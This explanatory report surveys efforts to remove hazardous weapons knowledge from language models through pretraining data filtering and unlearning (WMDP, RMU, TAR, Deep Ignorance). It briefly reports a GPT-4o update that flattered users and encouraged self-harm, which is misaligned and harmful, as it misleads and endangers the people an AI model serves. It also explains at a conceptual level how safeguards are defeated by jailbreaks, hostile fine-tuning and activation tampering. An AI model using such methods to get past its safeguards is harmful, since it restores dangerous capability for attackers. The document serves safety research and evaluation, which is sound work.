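# Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AI Models: Unlearning, Data Filtering and Their Uptake by AI Developers

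## Removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, and the alternatives

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text, a small part of which relates to weapons. Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone build biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Researchers have developed two ways to produce a model without it. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text from the training corpus before the model learns from it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. Much of the public work on both methods comes from nonprofits, universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rather than from the large AI companies.

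The alternative is to leave the knowledge in the model and restrict its use. A developer can train the model to decline dangerous requests, or use a second model to screen prompts and responses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that its members rely more heavily on safeguards that act after release, because they can implement and assess those more reliably.

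By 2025, AI companies themselves were treating the danger as a real possibility. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects several of their statements. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

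Removing hazardous knowledge is awkward because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, the virology that would help an attacker also helps people who design vaccines.

### One question, from training text to answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Whether the chatbot gives a useful answer depends partly on decisions its developer made months earlier.

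Developers first gather text from across the internet, including virology papers, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter it. The data filter may be a list of keywords, a classifier (a small model that sorts documents into categories), or both in sequence. If the filter works, the model is never trained on those papers.

Filters miss some dangerous text and remove some harmless text, because a corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents in many languages and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Another concern, raised by the Frontier Model Forum, is that a model might develop a dangerous capability by combining benign material that no filter would catch. It is not yet known how often this happens in practice.

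A user can also give the model back the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions on the removed subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They add that an attacker with a search tool may gain little from the model, since a person could run the same search without it. That is reassuring only if the right paper is easy to find and understand. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

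Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model learns to predict text, and each time it makes an error, the training algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Many developers finish with a shorter stage on higher-quality text, called annealing or midtraining. Anything the model has learned about viruses is now stored in its weights, not in a separate file that the developer could delete. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so a developer who discovers the problem now will not want to start again.

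Unlearning is appealing because it works on the weights directly. Most methods fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset, to suppress the unwanted knowledge and preserve the rest. But more fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues cite an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a capability and leaves the capability underneath intact. Attack results fit this explanation, as Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small update of the weights, have consistently undone the leading methods. The best resistance they know of in tests by people other than a method's inventors was around several hundred steps.

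Refusal training happens after pretraining, when the developer turns the raw model into an assistant. The developer shows the model examples of dangerous requests and polite refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines the question about the virus. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a user can still get at it with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that disguises or reframes the request so that the model complies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's habit of refusing, in some experiments with only dozens of harmful examples. Refusal training can also go too far and make the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

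The last type of safeguard works from outside the model. A classifier safeguard is a separate model that screens the user's prompt, the draft answer, or both, and blocks content that looks dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one example. A variant that needs less computing, the linear probe, checks the main model's internal computations for warning patterns. Classifiers add computing cost and delay, and a strict setting catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. In principle, attackers can get past them with a series of requests that each look innocent. Developers can also control access, for instance by checking identities and giving verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions.

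### What changes when anyone can download the weights

Refusals, classifiers and identity checks all work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, as with a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Some companies let customers modify closed models too, by fine-tuning them through the company's service, but the company can still inspect the data and cut the customer off.

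A developer that releases a model's weights cannot enforce its safeguards or withdraw the model, as Casper and colleagues explain. A user who runs the model at home can leave out the classifier and fine-tune away the refusals. No one else sees the prompts, so no one can spot misuse or ban an account. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

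Safeguards on open models can fail by accident, too. O'Brien and colleagues found that an unlearning-style defence quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. A company that trains a model on its own documents might disable a safeguard in the same way without noticing.

Researchers tried a range of attacks on 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and tampered with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's announcement *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The university led the work with the nonprofit FAR.AI.

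The case for removal is strongest when outsiders have the model's weights. If a model never learned the virology, an attacker who strips its refusals gets little help from it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research lab that led the filtering work of the same name, makes that argument and adds that refusals and input filters are only plausibly effective where users reach the model through channels the developer monitors. A model that lacks the knowledge still lacks it when someone runs the weights outside those channels.

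With enough data and fine-tuning, an attacker can teach any model anything, so researchers speak of a safeguard's tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning or other modification it withstands before the capability returns. In practice, they hope to make the attacker's work onerous. Casper and colleagues are not sure that even this is achievable, because thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training data on the forbidden subject may be harder to get than computing time, but they consider that unsettled too.

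The case for removing dangerous knowledge is weaker for closed models, but classifiers miss some attacks, and a model without the knowledge has less to leak when they do. A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in the prompt, which is a weakness in an open model but could be useful in a closed one. EleutherAI suggests that a company could connect its filtered model to a library of dual-use material for trusted users only.

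More is at stake as open models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind the best closed models. The gap had narrowed since the previous edition in January 2025.

### Reading a test score against chance

To know whether removal worked, researchers have to measure what a model knows, and they mostly do it with multiple-choice questions. The usual test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge thought to precede the hazardous kind. Its questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing and guesses will score about 25%. Complete removal therefore looks like 25%, not zero. (A score far below that would be odd, since a model has to recognise right answers in order to avoid them so reliably.)

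What counts is above-chance accuracy, the score minus what guessing would earn. The share of it that a method removes is:

share removed = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing)

In a hypothetical case, a model scores 65% before treatment and 35% after, on a test where guessing would score 25%. The raw score has fallen by 30 points, a little under half. But only 40 of the original 65 points were above chance, so the method removed 30 of those 40 points, or 75% of the measured knowledge.

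The formula assumes that a model with no biology knowledge would score 25%, which can be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. In the invented case, a method that erased all biology knowledge but left the model with a tendency to pick long answers would lower the score from 65% to 46%. By the formula, it would have removed slightly less than half of the knowledge. The same flaw can make a model look knowledgeable when it has only learned how tests are written. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

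Even a clean score measures only recall of facts related to weapons. Building a weapon would also take laboratory skill, planning and troubleshooting, which no multiple-choice test measures.

### What developers can do with outside work, and how anyone would know

A developer that learns of this research can respond in four ways. It can adopt the published method or something plainly derived from it. It can build its own version of filtering or unlearning. It can try removal, judge it too weak or its drawbacks too great, and rely on refusals and classifiers instead. Or it can disclose nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed anything. A company may respond differently for different models.

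Several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others, could link a company's decision to outside work. The most direct is a citation in a model's technical documents, especially next to a description of the method. Reuse of a benchmark is easier to find but is weaker evidence, because a company that reports WMDP scores may have used nothing else from the research behind the benchmark. Joint authorship shows that people inside and outside the company worked on the problem together. Hiring a researcher who developed a method shows only that the idea could have reached the company that way.

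Dates are most useful for ruling out influence. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it wrote that it had reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an older model. *Deep Ignorance* appeared that same month, so it cannot have been the source of those filters. The paper came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, none of which is a commercial developer.

Evidence of every kind is scarce, mainly because companies say so little about their training data. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and the originator of the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune in August 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). She said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard the details of pretraining from competitors and also worry about copyright claims. Biderman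 was promoting a paper that emphasized its own openness, but developers' documents support her account. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public mentions of filtering for harmful content and found none that gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or how it had checked the result.

When a developer doesn't mention filtering its training data for safety, it is hard to tell whether it did so. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Four contained no mention of curating data for safety, but the researchers warn that a company may do such work without mentioning it. Developers also have a reasonable motive for some secrecy, since a collection of everything a filter caught would be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but did not release the documents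 they removed.

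## The Center for AI Safety's unlearning benchmark and method

In early 2024, researchers had no good public way to check whether they had removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Governments and AI companies were building tests of dangerous capabilities but kept them private. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, gathered a group of academics and consultants to write a public benchmark, called WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a new unlearning method meant as a first demonstration of how the benchmark could be used.

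### Questions close to the danger

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. (An earlier release had 4,157 questions and came with an earlier version of the method under the name CUT, according to the announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*.)

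A public test of how to build a weapon would help people build one, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The middle is expert knowledge, for instance in virology, that someone would probably need to build a weapon. The highest is instructions for making weapons. WMDP tests only the middle level. Its questions cover precursors to the hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. Li and colleagues expected that a model without the middle level would also lack much of the highest.

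Some draft questions still came too close to the most hazardous knowledge, so the team asked specialists to flag anything sensitive and removed what they flagged. Two more experts judged every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concern was about those fields. Outside lawyers then helped check the whole set against US export-control law.

The researchers kept 122 of the discarded biology questions private and tested a model on them before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. This is the best evidence in the paper that the proxy works, but it comes from one small model, and with only 122 questions a score can be off by about eight percentage points in either direction by chance.

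The WMDP paper points out that a low score on the benchmark is easier to interpret than a high one, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to put them together in the right order.

The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge from models, as they had with knowledge from the other two fields. They thought the chemistry questions were useful for measuring danger, but they were less sure that removing the knowledge would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities. The largest group of chemistry questions, 127 of the 408, covers general knowledge of the materials involved, which may help explain their caution.

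### How RMU works

The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for each token, a list of thousands of numbers that represents what the model has computed about the token so far. RMU trains the model so that activations become useless to later layers when the text is hazardous and stay as they were when it is harmless.

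RMU needs a forget dataset and a retain dataset. For biology, the forget dataset consists of the scientific papers that the question writers had drawn on. For cybersecurity, the team collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept those that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detailed offensive cybersecurity content. The retain dataset is Wikipedia text. The team had also collected ordinary biology and computing text for the retain dataset, but RMU worked better without it, because text so close to the hazardous subject risked reteaching the model some of what it was meant to forget.

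RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, so a low score doesn't come from learning which questions to fail. But it does train on the papers used to write the biology questions, which probably makes the benchmark easier for RMU than removing hazardous knowledge in practice, where nobody has a list of exactly the papers that matter.

Before training starts, the program draws a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1, with as many entries as an activation, and scales it to length 1. This random direction, *u*, stays the same throughout training and is multiplied by a setting called *c*. Training pushes the activations of hazardous text toward the resulting vector, *c·u*, which has no meaning of its own.

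The forget loss measures how far those activations still are from that target:

forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖new activation − c·u‖²

The new activation comes from one chosen layer of the model being trained. The double bars stand for the length of the difference, which the formula then squares. The program averages this squared length over the tokens in each text and then over texts. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which moves the activations toward *c·u*.

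Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let *c* be 6.5, the value the authors used for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The target is then (3.9, 5.2). For a token with the activation (1, 2), the forget loss is:

(1 − 3.9)² + (2 − 5.2)² = 8.41 + 10.24 = 18.65

If training moves the activation to (3.5, 5), the loss falls to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Training also pushes the activations of all other hazardous tokens toward the same point, so later layers can no longer easily distinguish them.

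The activation in this example also grew in length from 2.2 to 6.1, and the length seems to matter more than the direction. CUT, the earlier version, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. In further tests, a random direction worked just as well if the activations grew by the same amount.

The retain loss holds everything else in place. It compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original:

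retain loss = average over harmless tokens of ‖new activation − original activation‖²

If a harmless token's activation drifted from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9), its retain loss would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The program adds the two losses together with a weight, α:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

For Zephyr, α was 1,200, so the tiny drift on the harmless token would add 24 to the total, more than the 18.65 reduction available from the hazardous one. A weight this large leaves the model very little room to change how it handles ordinary text.

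RMU changes only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it. The chosen layer was layer 7 in Zephyr and layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B. In all three layers, RMU changes only the feed-forward blocks, which the researchers took to encode knowledge. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, it alternates between the two subjects with each update. The researchers tried runs of 150 to 500 updates, which take almost no compute compared with pretraining.

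### What RMU removed, and what else went with it

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. MMLU is a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
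| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

On WMDP's biology questions, RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy, 89% of Yi's and 82% of Mixtral's. Overall MMLU scores fell by two points at most, and scores on a test of conversation barely changed. RMU did much better than the three older methods tested on Zephyr. Of those, SCRUB removed the most biology knowledge, but it still left accuracy on the biology questions at 43.8% and almost wrecked the model's ability to hold a conversation.

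The damage is concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous material. Zephyr lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions, a larger share than it lost on the hazardous material itself, and Yi scored slightly below chance. In computer security, the three models lost between 40% and 64% of their above-chance accuracy. College biology scores fell by no more than five points, so RMU spares most of biology, but a vaccine researcher would find the treated model close to useless for virology.

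Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. With only Wikipedia as the retain dataset, RMU cannot separate the parts of virology to keep from those to remove. They suggest that a company could serve the treated model to the public and give approved virologists and security professionals access to the original.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that had lost its knowledge of biology but still used ordinary test-taking strategies could therefore score well above 31%. The treated models did not, which suggests that RMU disrupts how they process anything that looks like hazardous biology, and not just their recall of facts.

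### How much of the knowledge came back

Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge themselves by training linear probes on the treated models' activations, but the probes did only slightly better than guessing. From this, they concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide information. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the treated version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, they ran the search on only one question from each field. The Center for AI Safety went further than the paper in its announcement, saying that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

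In one experiment, however, the authors fine-tuned a treated model on the cybersecurity forget dataset, and its score recovered. They also conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They had a good reason not to worry too much about this, since they had designed RMU for closed models. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can run RMU afterwards, just before putting the model into service. They left the problem of open models to future work.

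*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 analysis by other researchers that attributed much of RMU's effect to random noise, which enters the activations when the model detects a harmful context. Cancelling the noise makes much of the knowledge available again. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that this approach raised the treated Zephyr model's accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 54.2%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. About 70% of the lost accuracy therefore returned without any retraining, though the other 30% might still have been real forgetting.

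Unlearning probably hadn't removed the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Princeton, refined the approach and reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model. They had only altered activations while the model was running, which taught it nothing new, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

They also compared RMU with ordinary safety training, in which they taught the same model to refuse questions on the WMDP topics. This table gives accuracy on the biology questions, in per cent.

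| Condition | RMU | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| With the safeguard | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| After brief fine-tuning on harmless text | 61.6 | 57.0 |
| After cancelling the safeguard's effect on activations | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| With adversarial prompts | 53.9 | 49.0 |
| Reading answers from earlier layers | 31.8 | 48.2 |

RMU did better than refusal training only when the researchers tried to read answers out of the model's earlier layers. Under the other three attacks, the RMU model did worse, ending up with a higher score than the refusal-trained model. These results weaken the main argument for RMU, which was that a jailbroken model would have nothing to reveal. However, RMU did much less damage to the model's general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score by one point, compared with more than eight for refusal training.

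The adversarial prompts matter most for closed models, because anyone can type a prompt. But the researchers needed the model's weights to find prompts that worked, and customers of a closed model don't have them. So these results are a much bigger problem for open models than for the closed models Li and colleagues had in mind.

When fine-tuning restores knowledge that a model had unlearned, it may simply have taught the knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule that out. Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of historical events, and researchers then reteach it four fifths of them. If the dates are really gone, this shouldn't help with the remaining fifth, since the year of one event can't be inferred from the year of another. But if the model has only learned to withhold dates, retraining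 it on some of them may lead it to give the rest as well.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on historical dates, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They applied RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly to Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. In every case, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr that the WMDP team had released, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

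The 88% is a ratio of raw scores, so guessing inflates it. If the original model scored 65%, the retrained model would score 57.2% and recover about 80% of the original's above-chance accuracy, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, and after retraining it still did well on the dates it was supposed to have forgotten.

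Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. When they taught a model random birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods held up fairly well, with recovery below 35%, but RMU did not. Experiments on freshly taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is on knowledge from pretraining, the kind that matters for weapons. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that a method might pass their test without removing anything if it hid every fact in a different place.

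In a January 2025 survey, Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which unlearned knowledge came back after a little fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated text. They also argue that a model might reconstruct the missing knowledge by combining harmless facts it still has, a concern the Frontier Model Forum shares about filtered data. And a model that no longer understands security flaws might miss them in code it is writing. The survey doesn't measure how often either problem occurs. Barez and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, think unlearning is best suited to privacy, where the task is to delete particular records and not a whole ability. For weapons knowledge, they see it as one tool among several.

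### Training a model to resist tampering

Some of the researchers behind WMDP tried to fix this weakness in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). They reasoned that if fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, the developer should simulate that fine-tuning in advance. Their method is called tampering attack resistance (TAR).

TAR starts with a model in which some simpler method has already suppressed the hazardous knowledge. The training program then plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back. It checks how well the attack worked, returns to the model as it was before the attack, and adjusts those weights so that the same attack would have worked less well. For the weapons-knowledge models, it went through this cycle 750 times. The formula resembles RMU's, except that the first part looks at the model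 after an attack:

total loss = λ₁ × (tamper-resistance loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (retain loss on harmless text)

The two λ settings determine how much each part counts. When the team trained for the largest possible errors on hazardous text after an attack, the model resisted only the first few steps of the attack. It worked better to train for uncertainty, so that the attacked model assigns equal probability to the possible next words. With that goal, the model eventually resisted all 64 steps.

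In the first results, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% on WMDP biology without protection. RMU lowered the score to 31.2%, but it averaged 64.9% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. TAR lowered it to 28.1%, and the average after the attacks was only 35.2%. Measured by accuracy above chance, the attacks left the RMU model with 88% of the original knowledge and the TAR model with 22%. After attacks, the TAR model also scored only 28.6% in cybersecurity and 27.1% in chemistry, which this team did try to remove.

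In the biology experiment, the model's score on MMLU subjects outside the forbidden area fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of 30% of its above-chance accuracy. That score excludes the subjects closest to the hazardous material, so it can't be used to detect the kind of damage RMU did to virology or to determine whether Li and colleagues were right to worry about chemistry.

An average over 26 attacks can also overstate a defense's strength, because a real attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less reliable against some types of fine-tuning unlike those in its training, but they expected that later work could easily fix this.

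In a 2024 paper on the durability of safeguards for open models, Qi and colleagues repeated the evaluation of TAR and of another defence with small changes, such as a different random seed or different fine-tuning data. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) write in *A Few Steps Further* that these changes were enough to overturn the original conclusions.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) included a released TAR model in the Waterloo tests of 21 open models, reported in *TamperBench*. They scored how harmful each model's answers became, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the attack that worked best against it. The TAR model scored 0.12 lower than the same model without a defence, which scored 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format,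 and the rest from wrong answers. When the team applied TAR to three models themselves, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the other two. These experiments bear only indirectly on knowledge removal, because they measured whether models refuse harmful requests, but the large loss of ability and small gain in protection make TAR hard to recommend to developers.

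Zloczower and colleagues think such defences fail because they prepare only for a limited attacker, which was true of all 15 defences they surveyed. TAR, for instance, trains a model against simulated attacks of 64 steps, but a real attacker can keep going. They tested six of the defences on four open models by letting the same attack run for longer. The six did not include TAR, but they did include an unlearning method originally built for WMDP biology and adapted to cover harmful answers in general. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability, which makes the result less useful to an attacker.

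Researchers are still developing new unlearning methods. Since nobody can list every harmful text in advance, *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) has the developer specify only what the model should keep, and trains the model to forget everything else. That might suit a model with one narrow job, but it is hard to see how it would work for a general assistant. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and *RepSelect* (2026) aim to stop knowledge from returning after fine-tuning. It would be unwise to trust any such method before outsiders have attacked it, since TAR also did well in its inventors' own tests. Researchers also still describe the problem in much the same way. In May 2026, the background section of *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) warned that unlearned knowledge can often be recovered and that much of it may remain in the weights.

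### Who took up the benchmark, and who took up the method

WMDP has been adopted much more widely than RMU. It is now a standard dataset for work on hazardous knowledge, and the researchers who showed RMU's weaknesses used WMDP to do it. O'Brien and colleagues adapted it to measure filtering, and Anthropic has used it in its own filtering research, but using the benchmark does not count as uptake of RMU.

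The unlearning research has some weak links to the large AI companies. The WMDP paper lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among its affiliations. Roger was at Anthropic when his paper with Deeb came out, although the work took place at Redwood Research, a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites both the TAR paper and the critique by Qi and colleagues, so at least some people at OpenAI knew of the method and the case against it. These links neither show nor rule out that a frontier developer has used RMU or any other unlearning method in a released model.

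Developers would have reasons to hesitate before using RMU. Brief fine-tuning can undo it, which matters most for open models. Fine-tuning is less of a risk for closed models, and Li and colleagues designed RMU for them. But a closed-model developer would have to accept a model that is bad at ordinary virology and may answer in gibberish, whereas refusal training would produce a polite refusal.

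## The Deep Ignorance experiments on filtering pretraining data

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, and in most tests the knowledge was still in the weights afterward. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study led by EleutherAI, tried to keep the knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text with most of the relevant biology removed, then tried to teach the models what had been removed. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

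### A document's route through the filter

The main corpus holds about 410 million English web documents. A program checked each one against a list of 6,178 technical terms. About 92% contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. This step took very little compute because it only looked up words.

The team made the list from about 15,000 of the scientific papers that Li and colleagues had gathered as RMU's forget dataset for biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out terms from each paper that would rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. Like RMU, the filter therefore had the advantage of starting from the papers behind the exam questions.

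In tests, the list flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share is probably far lower on the web, where target documents are much rarer than in the test set.

If the hospital's page contains two listed terms, the simpler version of the filter removes it, while the two-stage version sends it to a classifier. The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the same content in other kinds of text.

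The classifier processes each document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains the unwanted material. The team set the threshold at about 1% and removed the whole document if any chunk exceeded it. With a threshold of 50%, the two-stage filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

Removing that much text leaves less training data, especially about science. For the annealing stage, the two-stage filter replaced the removed text with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which might include our hospital page. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, later said this replacement step was easy to overlook but prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge.

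The paper concentrates on two filters. The strong filter uses only the list in both stages, and removes 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of annealing documents. The weak filter works the same way in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removes 5.0% of documents. The name "weak" is slightly misleading, since the two filters are equally strict for 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

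O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much data rather than too little. They were surprised by how little this hurt the models, and came to think that developers should worry more about removing too little.

### Why outsiders work at this size

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Almost a quarter of the annealing data was academic papers. The team included more science than usual to give the unfiltered model a good chance of learning the subject. The models had the same design and settings and trained on the same number of tokens, so any large difference in their scores should come from the filtering.

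A standard rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. For these models:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

The team actually used about 3.1 × 10²² floating-point operations, mainly because its software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. One full run took 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

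At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $31,000. The formula multiplies parameters by tokens, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need a hundred times as much computing and cost about $3 million. A filtering experiment also needs several models to compare. The team released four separately pretrained models, some of which it finished in more than one way. Its computing contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000, which would not have covered even one model at the larger size.

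Even the most thorough version of the filter took only 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the operations used in training. About half of those operations came from having a language model write examples for the classifier, which a developer would need to do only once. The percentage should also fall for larger models, since the compute needed to filter a corpus doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it.

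Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip time. It ran on 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which is 18% of the time needed to train one model. The share is probably higher by this measure because filtering used the chips much less efficiently than training did. Still, a developer can use the same filtered corpus for many models.

### What the filtered models knew

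The team stopped training when the unfiltered model got just over half of WMDP's biology questions right. It then used its two stricter versions of the test, one with the 868 multiple-choice questions that are harder to guess and one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 25% in the first three columns of results. The last column averages MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

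| Filter in pretraining, then annealing | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| List, then list (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List, then list and classifier (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier, then list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

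When the models rated each answer separately, the strong filter removed all of the above-chance accuracy and the weak filter removed 84%. On the multiple-choice questions, the strong filter removed only 42% and the weak filter only 50%. EleutherAI's summary that filtering brought the models close to random chance is therefore true only of the first test.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the remaining multiple-choice score comes from general test-taking tricks. That is plausible, but a model might also know just enough to recognise a right answer next to three wrong ones. They did rule out the possibility that the filtered models scored lower because the filter had removed exam-style text and left them unfamiliar with the format. When they trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points and the gap remained.

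Filtering barely reduced the models' general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by almost nothing. The small differences between the filters, including the apparent improvements, could be due to chance, since the team released only one model for each filter.

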